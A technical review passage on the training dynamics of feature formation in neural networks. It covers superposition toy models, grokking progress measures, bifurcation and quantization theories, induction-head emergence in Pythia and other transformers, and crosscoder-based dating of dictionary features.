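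Elhage and colleagues trained one such network on many equally important, equally sparse features and tracked each feature's dimensionality. All the features ended up in opposite pairs, but during training some features' dimensionalities jumped between values and swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. In another run, with two groups of three correlated features in three dimensions, the loss curve had distinct stages, each with a different rearrangement of the features' geometry. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these, but they called this part of their work a brief detour and based it on a few example runs.

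*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) works out where the plateaus lie for a network that stores six features in two dimensions, with only one feature active at a time. It proves that certain regular polygon arrangements of the feature directions are critical points, where the gradient is zero. At the pentagon, for example, five features have directions and the sixth has none. Training runs stayed for long stretches at the loss values of these critical points and dropped quickly from one to the next.

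One sequence went from arrangements of four features to the pentagon, with a loss of 0.0687, and then to a variant with a loss of 0.0618. In this last drop, the network only learned to output a constant 1/12 for the missing feature, that feature's average value in the data, and added no new direction. A sudden drop in the loss therefore doesn't always mean that a feature has formed.

Chen and colleagues started these runs close to a four-feature arrangement to make the transitions easier to see. The runs show that such jumps can occur, but not how common they are from an ordinary random start.

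The Bayesian transitions in the paper's title concern the amount of data, not training time. Given *n* data points, Bayesian statistics assigns every setting of the weights a probability. Most of the probability goes to the arrangement with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n + c$$

where *L* is the loss, *c* is roughly constant and $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. It is lower when more of the nearby settings fit equally well. The pentagon has $\lambda$ = 7 and *L* = 0.0687, and the hexagon, which stores all six features, has $\lambda$ = 8.5 and *L* = 0.0482. With little data, the simpler pentagon can win. Because *n* grows faster than log *n*, the hexagon wins eventually. Chen and colleagues found the switch at 600 to 700 data points, close to the predicted 600.

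However, they never saw gradient descent jump from the pentagon to the hexagon. A Bayesian transition therefore doesn't imply that training will make the same jump, and it doesn't predict the step at which a jump would occur. They hypothesize the converse, that every jump during training has an underlying Bayesian transition. Their analysis supports this for most of the jumps they saw and is inconclusive for two.

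These toy models differ from Pythia in several ways. A network with two dimensions can add a feature only if the others move, but Pythia's 768 dimensions allow so many nearly perpendicular directions that a new feature may need little rearrangement. The toy network receives its features ready-made and only has to store them, whereas a language model must first compute a concept such as user authentication from the text. Features in real text also vary in frequency, which can make the jumps less abrupt. When Elhage and colleagues trained a series of separate models, each with one feature rarer relative to the other four than in the last, the pentagon deformed smoothly at first and collapsed into two opposite pairs only when that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others.

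### Hidden progress before a visible jump

Sometimes a mechanism forms gradually and only the behaviour that depends on it changes abruptly. The best-studied case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but gets new examples right only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Accuracy on these pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the rest stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs) and then rose to nearly 100%.

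The trained network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. The logit of each possible answer *c* is approximately a weighted sum of terms

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\Big)$$

which are all largest when *c* is the correct sum of the inputs *a* and *b*. The network in the main experiment used five values of *k*, its key frequencies.

Knowing this mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at earlier epochs. Their restricted loss uses only the parts of the logits that belong to the key frequencies, so it measures how well the mechanism works by itself. Their excluded loss measures how well the network does on its training pairs without those parts.

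| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The mechanism formed over about 8,000 epochs, while the training loss and the loss on new pairs barely changed. The visible jump came during cleanup, when weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removed the memorised solution. A dictionary feature that followed this pattern would strengthen gradually before the model's answers changed abruptly, so the date of that change would be weak evidence of when the feature strengthened.

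*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures can therefore miss an early version of the mechanism that works differently, in this case one that uses other frequencies. Xu and colleagues' measure of feature formation has the same limitation because it also starts from the end of training. Nanda and colleagues add that their measures can't predict when the jump will come.

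The long delay also depends on the training setup. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. With enough training pairs, the losses on training and new pairs fell sharply together. Language models train on far more varied data, so a long delay between the two falls is less likely for them, but both losses could still fall sharply.

### Yang's bifurcation theory

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) tries to identify when a network's activations can first be divided into clusters. The method attaches a probe that doesn't influence the network's training. It describes the activations *z* as *K* clusters, each with its own centre and all with the same precision $\beta$, which is higher for narrower clusters. At first, all the centres are at the average activation.

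Whether they stay there depends on the curvature of the probe's loss in the direction in which they could separate most easily:

$$\frac{\beta}{K}\,\big(1 - \beta\,\lambda_{\max}\big)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the activations along their most variable direction. While the curvature is positive, the centres return to the average after a small push. Once it is negative, they move apart. The sign changes at the critical precision

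$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}(\mathrm{Cov}\,z)}$$

If the largest variance is 4, for instance, the critical precision is 0.25. At $\beta$ = 0.2 the bracket equals 0.2 and the centres stay together, and at $\beta$ = 0.3 it equals −0.2 and they separate. This change is a bifurcation, in which one stable state is replaced by others. As the network's activations spread out during training, $\beta_c$ falls, so the probe can cross the threshold without a sudden change in the network.

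The separation $\varepsilon$ between the centres then follows

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (\beta - \beta_c)\,\varepsilon - \alpha\,\varepsilon^3 + \text{noise}$$

where the cubic term, with its positive constant $\alpha$, eventually stops the growth. Just above the threshold, $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially but very slowly. Growing from 0.001 to 0.1, a factor of 100, takes about $4.6/(\beta-\beta_c)$, or 46 time units if $\beta$ exceeds $\beta_c$ by 0.1 and 460 if it exceeds it by 0.01. As in the linear network, the change begins long before it is visible.

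Yang tested this on modular addition. With a modulus of 97 and a weight decay of 1, the probe crossed the threshold at about step 37, but the network didn't generalise until about step 8,900. With a weight decay of 0.1, generalisation took about 147,000 steps. Without weight decay, the probe crossed the threshold just as early, but none of the three networks generalised within 50,000 steps.

These runs are a problem for using the equation to determine when a feature forms. It predicts faster growth the further $\beta$ is above $\beta_c$, yet the networks without weight decay ended furthest above the threshold and never generalised. Yang attributes the delay to weight decay and treats the measured relationship between weight decay and the delay as an empirical finding, not a prediction of the theory. Crossing the threshold is therefore at most a precondition for the visible change.

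The theory also doesn't give a formation time for any feature in Pythia, because activations in layer 6 of Pythia-160M vary so much more in one direction than in the others that a probe attached to them starts out above the threshold. Yang instead trained SAEs on these activations and followed the SAEs' own features. The main SAE had 2,048 features, with 64 active per token, and was trained for 20,000 steps. For each feature, Yang took the 100 tokens that activate it most strongly and measured its part-of-speech purity, the share of those tokens that belong to their most common part of speech.

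Before about step 200, a feature's purity barely predicted its final purity. By step 1,000, the rank correlation between the two was 0.41. The purest tenth of features at that point ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the least pure tenth and 0.22 by chance. Yang calls this a feature lottery because much of a feature's final quality is settled early.

The language model was frozen throughout, so the experiment shows when features form in the dictionary, not when they form in the model. Its step 1,000 is a step of SAE training, unrelated to step 1,000 of Pythia's training, around which emergent features begin to grow. The correlation is also weak support for the bifurcation theory, because the theory predicts only a positive correlation, which any dictionary whose features change gradually would probably show too.

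The experiment matters for studies that train a new SAE at every checkpoint, because each dictionary goes through its own abrupt formation. It also reveals a bias in matching. When Yang paired features by firing pattern and then correlated their purity, the correlation was already about 0.30 near the start of SAE training, when it should have been zero. Purity is computed from the firing pattern, so pairing features with similar patterns also pairs features with similar purity.

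### Many abrupt gains in a smooth loss curve

The loss can fall smoothly even if features form abruptly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, or quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. In this model, the *k*-th most useful skill helps on a share of examples proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If every skill lowers the loss equally on the examples where it helps, a network with the *n* most useful skills has an excess loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If learning a skill also takes a number of training steps inversely proportional to how often it helps, the excess loss after *S* steps is proportional to $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, a smooth power law.

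They built an artificial task with this structure. It has 500 subtasks, some far more common than others, and each is to determine whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a two-layer network that learns to imitate another network. The first network learns each of the other's neurons in a short period compared with the time before it, and the total loss still follows a power law.

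A smooth total loss is equally compatible with gradual learning. For example, let $\alpha = 1$, and suppose skill *k* contributes $1/k^2$ to the loss until the network learns it. In the abrupt version, the network learns skill *k* all at once at step $100k^2$. In the gradual version, the contribution of skill *k* shrinks from the first step in proportion to $e^{-S/(100k^2)}$, where $S$ is the training step.

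| Step | Skills learned (abrupt) | Latest drop, as share of loss before it | Loss (abrupt) | Loss (gradual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 61% | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 400 | 2 | 39% | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 22% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 12% | 0.118 | 0.111 |
| 25,600 | 16 | 6% | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| 102,400 | 32 | 3% | 0.031 | 0.028 |

In both versions, the loss soon starts to halve each time the number of steps quadruples. The individual drops in the abrupt version become too small to notice, and no skill in the gradual version has a plateau. We therefore can't tell from the total loss curve which kind of learning took place. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) favours the gradual kind, with a network learning many quanta in parallel instead of one after another.

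Separating the two requires breaking the loss into parts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* by tracking the loss on individual tokens in their contexts as a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained on 300 billion tokens. Each token's loss fell mostly during one limited stretch of training, and an S-shaped curve fitted the drop well. By combining the distribution of the times when these drops occurred with one typical drop shape, they closely reproduced how fast the total loss fell.

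When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, they found that predictions of a few tokens improved sharply at one size, but predictions of most tokens improved at several. They suggested that most tokens depend on several quanta, but they also said their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns is discrete. Because several features can contribute to the prediction of one token, a sharp drop in its loss may come from many features that each grew gradually, and a slow decline may come from several that each formed abruptly.

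## Induction heads and the features that depend on them

The formation of induction heads is the best-documented abrupt change inside real language models. In Pythia, where researchers have dated both the heads and dictionary features, the heads start to form in the first 1% of training, but many of the features that respond to repeated sequences appear much later.

### The two-step circuit

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and converts the results into attention weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream.

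*Understanding AI from the Inside* illustrates induction with the sequence A B C A B. C followed the first B, so a model that uses repetition should predict C again. This prediction takes two attention heads in different layers.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Added by the previous-token head | – | A | B | C | A |
| Does the addition match the current token, B? | – | No | Yes | No | No |

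In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. Position 3 then contains information about both its own token, C, and the preceding token, B. In a later layer, the induction head's query at position 5 represents B, and its key at each position represents the preceding token, using the information the previous-token head added. The query matches the key at position 3, so the head attends there, copies C and raises the logit of C. Without the previous-token head, position 3 would contain no information about B, and the induction head couldn't find the match.

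The circuit works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens. If a random sequence of length *n* appears twice in a row, the prefix-matching score of head *h* is

$$\mathrm{PS}_h = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_h(i,\; i-n+1)$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. The token at position *i* last occurred at *i* − *n*, so the score is the average attention to the token that came next. An induction head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to.

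Some models can perform induction in a second way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an earlier head that finds the previous copy of the current token and passes that copy's position to the induction head, which shifts it forward by one. This requires position information in the residual stream, and Pythia's design doesn't add any.

### The phase change in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within a short window, which they put at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 1 to 3 billion for their small models. In the same window, the prefix-matching scores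 of some heads rose and the loss curve had a bump, the only place where its descent steepened.

The losses on individual tokens fit this explanation. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, predictions of the last part of "The Dursleys" improved sharply because the name had occurred earlier. Predictions of the first "Mrs Potter" got worse because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

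One-layer models can't combine two heads in sequence, and they showed none of these changes. This is weak evidence by itself, since they differ from deeper models in many other ways. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could do both steps. They replaced each key $k_j$ with a mixture of it and the key before it,

$$k_j' = \sigma\, k_j + (1 - \sigma)\, k_{j-1}$$

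where training sets $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 for each head. With this change, a one-layer model went through the phase change and a two-layer model did so earlier than usual. Supplying the previous-token step thus brings the whole change forward. In small models without feedforward layers, removing the induction heads also removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues didn't have such tests for their largest models.

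Only the small models have enough checkpoints to show how abrupt the change was. They have one every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens. The change happened between 1 and 3 billion tokens, a range with around 40 checkpoints, so it was fast but took around 2,000 steps. In the larger models, each checkpoint comes after twice as many steps as the one before. In those with a constant number of tokens per step, only one checkpoint falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, at 4.3 billion. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that 15 points in time are weak evidence that two changes coincide. They also raise the possibility that models learn to combine layers in general during this period, and that induction heads are only one result.

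### Three parts that delay each other

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why induction heads form abruptly, using a small two-layer transformer. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The network had to give the matching label. Labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help. For a long time the network chose between the two labels it had seen, with accuracy near 50%. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99%.

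They then repeated the training while clamping parts of the circuit, that is, forcing the relevant activations to their correct values from the start. For these runs, they kept only one head in the second layer.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer attention pattern | Everything else | Similar to no clamping |
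| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | Much sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three smoothly growing parts together produce the phase change: the previous-token step, matching queries to keys, and copying the label to the output. The plateau mostly disappears when only one of these parts is left to learn.

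A simplified calculation shows why three parts can be much more abrupt than the two multiplied weights in Saxe and colleagues' linear network. Suppose the strength of the circuit is the product of three equal weights *w*, with target strength *s*. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

$$\tau \frac{dw}{dt} = w^2\,(s - w^3)$$

While *w* is small, it grows at a rate proportional to $w^2$, so the wait is about $\tau/(s w_0)$, where $w_0$ is the starting value. With two weights, the wait grows only with the logarithm of $1/w_0$. The results for *s* = 1 and $w_0$ = 0.01 are as follows.

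| | Time to half strength | Rise from 10% to 90% | Rise as share of half-way time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights | 4.6$\tau$ | 2.2$\tau$ | 48% |
| Three weights | 99$\tau$ | 2.0$\tau$ | 2% |

This predicts a fast smooth change, because the weights never jump. It also doesn't require any part to form first. Singh and colleagues' experiments show that each part is learned faster when the others are already in place, but they don't establish an order.

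Without clamping, several of the eight second-layer heads became induction heads at different times, so the experiments give no single date for induction head formation. The heads' contributions were additive. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. More image classes slowed the learning of the matching step, while more labels slowed the learning of the copying step.

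### The order of the steps

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive an order in which the parts of an induction head form in a simplified two-layer transformer. The network sees *N* pairs of items and labels and must give the label of a repeated item. They prove that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the weight space if the weights start at zero and each step is averaged over all possible data. In their experiments, an induction head needed only three of those dimensions, one each for the previous-token step, the matching and the output.

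When only these three can change, the output reaches half strength first, after a time proportional to *N*. Matching comes next and the previous-token step last, both after times proportional to $N^2$. The circuit runs in the reverse order. An untrained attention layer averages over the context. That average contains the correct label, diluted by a factor of about *N*, so learning to output it already helps. The untrained first layer also passes a little information about each item to its label, which gives matching a weak signal to use. Once matching and output are in place, the previous-token step has a strong gradient and grows quickly.

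The three parameters follow a continuous path, so the theory again predicts a fast but smooth change. But the order it predicts may not carry over to language models. The labels in this task are random, which makes the previous-token step useless except for induction. In ordinary text, the previous token has other uses. "New York" predicts the next word better than "York" alone, so a previous-token head could form before any induction head uses it.

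### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured when induction heads emerge in 35 models. They trained 29 GPT-2-style models on web text, varying the batch and context sizes, and added six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the highest prefix-matching score of any head and took the end of the flat first segment, where the score starts to rise, as the emergence point.

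The number of training steps before that point is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

where *B* is the number of sequences per step and *C* the number of tokens in each. Model size made no significant difference. For Pythia, *B* = 1,024 and *C* = 2,048, which gives step 390, or about 0.8 billion tokens. This falls between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512.

The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates how well the formula works, because both counts include the factor *BC*, which varies enormously between the models. They would correlate strongly even with a poor formula for *U*. Better evidence is that the formula usually explained 80–90% of the variance in models left out of the fit. For Olsson and colleagues' small models, which processed about a million tokens per step in contexts of 8,192, the formula predicts about 0.4 billion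 tokens, well before their window of 1 to 3 billion. The gap could be because their contexts were longer than any in the fit, or because their learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens. The warmup isn't needed for the phase change itself, though. In Aoyama and colleagues' models, it covered only the first 10 million tokens, and the formula puts every emergence point later than that.

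The formula predicts when the change happens, but not whether it is discontinuous. The measured curves are more consistent with a fast, smooth change, because their steepness varied with the data. Raising the share of passages with repeated word pairs made the rise steeper without changing when it started. Shorter contexts made the rise less steep, and no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

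Longer contexts made the heads form earlier here, whereas in Muşat and colleagues' theory longer contexts delay their formation. The two results are compatible. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context makes the right token harder to find but also provides more tokens per step and more repetitions to learn from. The theory includes only the first effect, since each of its steps already averages over all possible data.

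### A true discontinuity in the amount of data

Of these accounts, only *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) predicts a true discontinuity. It studies the previous-token head of the induction circuit, which it calls a copy head. The model has a single attention layer and must output the previous token at each position.

By symmetry, they reduce its attention pattern to a mixture of two simple ones,

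$$G = (1 - m)\,U + m\,S$$

where *U* spreads attention evenly over the sequence, *S* attends only to the previous token, and *m* is the share of *S*. They then work out which *m* is most probable after training on *P* sequences. With ordinary softmax attention, there are two competing solutions, one near even attention and one with a large *m*. As *P* grows, the second becomes more probable than the first, and the best *m* jumps from one to the other without passing through the values in between. In their main example, this happens at about 300 sequences. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, even attention first appears in a continuous transition and then gives way gradually to the previous-token pattern.

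Networks trained with Adam matched both predictions closely. However, each point on these curves is a separate network trained on a different amount of data, so the jump appears between finished networks. As with Chen and colleagues' Bayesian transitions, it doesn't follow that *m* jumps while a single network trains. The jump is also exact only in the limit of very large models and long sequences.

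Lavie and colleagues argue that a discontinuous transition gives no warning before a capability appears. This applies when someone trains networks on larger and larger datasets and looks only at the results. Within a single run, the weights move in small steps, and a measure of the attention pattern could reveal the change in progress.

### Previous-token and induction features in Pythia

Ge and colleagues looked for features related to this circuit in their crosscoder on layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, which has 32,768 features. They used fixed rules on the 20 text samples that activate each feature most strongly:

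- **Previous-token features** fire after a particular token. More than 80% of the tokens they fire on must follow the same token, ignoring case and spaces, and no single token may make up 30% or more of those they fire on.
- **Induction features** fire on the second A in a sequence A B … A B, but not on the first. There must be at least 20 such cases in the 20 samples.
- **Context-sensitive features** fire more than 4,000 times in the 20 samples, but fewer than 2 million times in 100 million tokens of text.

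For example, suppose a feature fires on 20 tokens, 17 of which (85%) follow "of", and the most common of the 20 tokens occurs four times (20%). This is a previous-token feature. If 12 of the 20 tokens were "course", the feature would fail the rule because it would mostly detect the phrase "of course".

The previous-token features arise around steps 1,000 to 5,000. The induction and context-sensitive features arise later and over a wider range, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues note that this order agrees with the dependence of induction heads on previous-token heads. The order is weak evidence for that dependence, because the head scores give a different timeline. Induction heads in Pythia start to form around step 390 according to Aoyama and colleagues' formula, before most of these previous-token features. The heads must therefore rely on previous-token information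 that already exists in some form, probably in earlier layers.

In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues linked features to induction more directly. They built sequences of random tokens in which a pattern from the middle recurs at the end, with a single capital letter as the correct next token. For each feature in layer 6, they estimated its effect on the log probability *m* of that letter:

$$\mathrm{attr}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\alpha} f_i\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial (\alpha f_i)}$$

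The sum averages the gradient over *N* = 10 values of $\alpha$ as the feature's activation $f_i$ is scaled up from zero. At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few tens of the highest-ranked features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few tens recovered it.

The features that contribute to this task include the three repeated-text features that the crosscoder splits across training. Pythia-160M therefore responds to repetition in general by about step 2,000, which is much closer to when the heads form than the late induction features of Pythia-6.9B are. But the ranking averages over all 32 checkpoints, so it favours features that last and could miss ones that matter only late in training.

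### Why heads could be fast and features slow

Part of the contrast comes from the time axis and from comparing different quantities. The table puts the dates on one scale. For the heads, it uses Olsson and colleagues' small models because those models have the most closely spaced checkpoints.

| | Tokens (billions) | Length (billions) | End divided by start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, small models | 1–3 | 2 | 3 |
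| Previous-token features, Pythia-6.9B | 2.1–10.5 | 8.4 | 5 |
| Induction features, Pythia-6.9B | 21–210 | 189 | 10 |

The period over which induction features form is more than 90 times as long as the window in which the heads form, but only about twice as wide on a logarithmic axis. It would be wide even if each feature formed quickly, because it covers many features that form at different times. But the choice of time axis doesn't explain why most induction features appear so long after the heads.

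The two measurements also concern different objects. A head's score shows whether it can follow a general rule on random tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues use only the best head in each model, whereas a feature responds to particular content in natural text. There are also far fewer induction heads than features they could supply. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30 of 1,024, have a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3. One head could supply hundreds of features, and the model may learn to use its output for common patterns before rare ones. If learning time is inversely proportional to how often a pattern helps, as in Michaud and colleagues' model, a tenfold range in frequency would produce the observed tenfold range in time. Induction features for common patterns should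 then form first, which researchers could check by counting how often each pattern occurs in the training text.

The layer may matter as well. The best induction head can be anywhere in the network, but heads after layer 16 can't affect the features that Ge and colleagues measured at that layer. If the first induction heads in Pythia-6.9B formed in later layers, the layer 16 features that depend on induction couldn't form until other induction heads appeared at or before layer 16. A crosscoder on a later layer would then find that such features formed earlier.

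The rules for classifying features could also favour late ones. They use each feature's strongest examples from a code shared by all checkpoints, and they require that an induction feature not fire on the first occurrence of a pattern. An early, imprecise version that sometimes fires there would not be counted. The general repeated-text features of Pythia-160M might also be left out, because they fire throughout long passages and so would be classified as context-sensitive. Temporal splitting could also add some late starts, but this is less likely in the crosscoder for Pythia-6.9B, which has eight features per dimension instead of 128.

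Later features may be more specialised versions of what the early heads provide. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that copy random sequences but also match by meaning. One attends to the corresponding word in a translation. Another, on lines such as "April fish: 0", attends to earlier lines with the same combination of categories about 65% of the time. A head can match months or animals only after the model represents those categories. As more concepts form in earlier layers, the same head can match more kinds of repetition, and new induction features can appear without any new head. This could still happen after the phase change, even though the in-context learning score stays roughly constant. Olsson and colleagues warn that the loss on the 50th token keeps falling, so keeping the score constant may require additional mechanisms.

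The early general response in Pythia-160M and the late specific features in Pythia-6.9B fit this last explanation best. But the two findings come from different models, layers and selection methods, and nobody has yet traced a late induction feature to the heads that supply it.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The experiment needs head scores and features from the same model. In Pythia-6.9B, one would first score every head at every available checkpoint and list the ones that are already induction heads at step 2,000. For each late induction feature, one would then choose a checkpoint shortly before it appears and another after it has formed.

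The explanations predict different results on two tests that could be run. The first would use a linear probe at the earlier checkpoint to check whether the activations in layer 16 already separate the tokens on which the feature later fires from similar tokens without a repetition. The second would remove the early heads at the later checkpoint and measure how much of the feature's activation remains.

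| Explanation | Probe before the feature appears | Feature after removing the early heads |
|---|---|---|
| The rules or the dictionary date the feature too late | Succeeds | Mostly disappears |
| Later features specialise the early heads' output | Fails | Mostly disappears |
| New induction heads supply the feature | Fails | Mostly remains |

Removing heads one at a time could give misleading results because the remaining heads can compensate for the missing one, as Singh and colleagues found. One should therefore remove the early heads as a group and compare the result with that of removing an equal number of other heads.

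If the feature disappears but the probe failed, transplanting attention patterns would show what changed. One would run the same text through both checkpoints and force the early heads in the later model to use their attention weights from the earlier one. Unlike feature directions, attention weights don't depend on how the activation space has rotated, so one can transfer them between checkpoints without alignment. If the feature still fires, the early heads already attended to the right tokens at the earlier checkpoint, and the model later changed what they copy or how it uses the result. If the feature stops firing, the heads only later learned to recognise that kind of repetition. Measuring the feature's activation also keeps changes in the readout from affecting the result.

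## Feature formation, the loss curve and the model's outputs

Drops in loss and jumps in accuracy do not reliably show when dictionary features form, though researchers often use them to date what a model has learned, as they did with the loss bump that accompanies induction heads. In Pythia, loss falls most steeply before most features emerge, and features keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. A model's outputs also depend on its readout, which is developing quickly around the time features emerge.

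### Token frequencies before features

At step 0, Pythia spreads its predictions almost evenly over about 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of about 10.8 nats. The loss then falls quickly, well before emergent features begin to grow around step 1,000. Ge and colleagues propose that training has two phases. In the statistical learning phase, the model learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. In the feature learning phase, it reduces the loss further by forming sparse features in superposition.

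To test this, they compared the model's predictions *P* with the real distribution *Q* in 10 million tokens of text, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The unigram version compares overall token frequencies, and the bigram version compares the distributions of the next token given the current one.

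Suppose a language has only two tokens, A and B, which are equally common, and each follows the other 90% of the time. A model that always gives both tokens a 50% chance has a unigram divergence of 0, a bigram divergence of 0.51 and a loss of 0.69 nats. Once the model has learned the pairs, both divergences are 0 and the loss is 0.33 nats. This is the entropy of the pair distribution and the lowest loss possible for a model that looks only at the current token.

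In Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, both divergences fell to low values early in training, and the loss approached the corresponding entropies at about the same time. The loss shows that the early models had learned little beyond these frequencies. The low divergences alone would be weak evidence of this, because a fully trained model should also match the frequencies.

The loss can fall so far without new features because predicting the next token from the current one requires only the current token's identity, which the residual stream contains from step 0. The model can learn token-pair frequencies by changing how its readout converts that identity into predictions, so the middle layers needn't represent anything new. Ge and colleagues' evidence supports the order of the two phases in these layers, but it doesn't show that completing the first phase triggers the second.

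They also measured how features share the activation space. For each checkpoint, they applied the dimensionality formula from the toy models of superposition to the crosscoder's decoder vectors. A feature's dimensionality is its squared length divided by the sum of the squared projections of all features, itself included, onto its direction. The sum of these values, the total feature dimensionality, equals the number of dimensions if the features spread evenly over the space and is lower if they crowd together. For example, three features of length 1 in two dimensions, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, have a dimensionality of 2/3 each, for a total of 2. If the angles are −30°, 0° and 30°, the dimensionalities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, for a total of 1.4.

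In both Pythia models, the total dimensionality of the features fell and then rose around the turn near step 1,000. In the 98,304-feature crosscoder on Pythia-160M, this total reached about 70% of the available dimensions. The share was lower in Pythia-6.9B, probably because its crosscoder was too small to represent more of the space. Ge and colleagues conclude that the model compresses its initialization features to make room for emergent ones.

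The total dimensionality could also have fallen because a few decoder vectors became very long. For example, a feature of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.1 with a feature of length 10 has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, even though the two are almost perpendicular. If learning token frequencies gives the activations a few dominant directions, the total will fall without any compression of the initialization features. Recalculating the total with all features present at a checkpoint scaled to the same length would distinguish the two explanations.

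### Agreement accuracy and the features behind it

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit and colleagues used jumps in accuracy to decide which checkpoints to compare. Their task was subject–verb agreement, in which the model should give the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. The model seems to have learned irregular plurals such as "octopi" by about 1 billion tokens, and sentences with a distracting clause by 4 billion. Its accuracy then remained stable until the end of training.

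The features behind this accuracy kept changing. To follow them, Bayazit and colleagues measured how much each feature of a three-checkpoint crosscoder contributes to the task. Let

$$m = \ln p(\text{wrong}) - \ln p(\text{correct})$$

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the increase in *m* when its activation is set to zero, which they estimated from gradients. It is positive for a feature that helps the model choose the correct verb. The relative indirect effect of feature *i* at checkpoint *c* is that checkpoint's share of the total:

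$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

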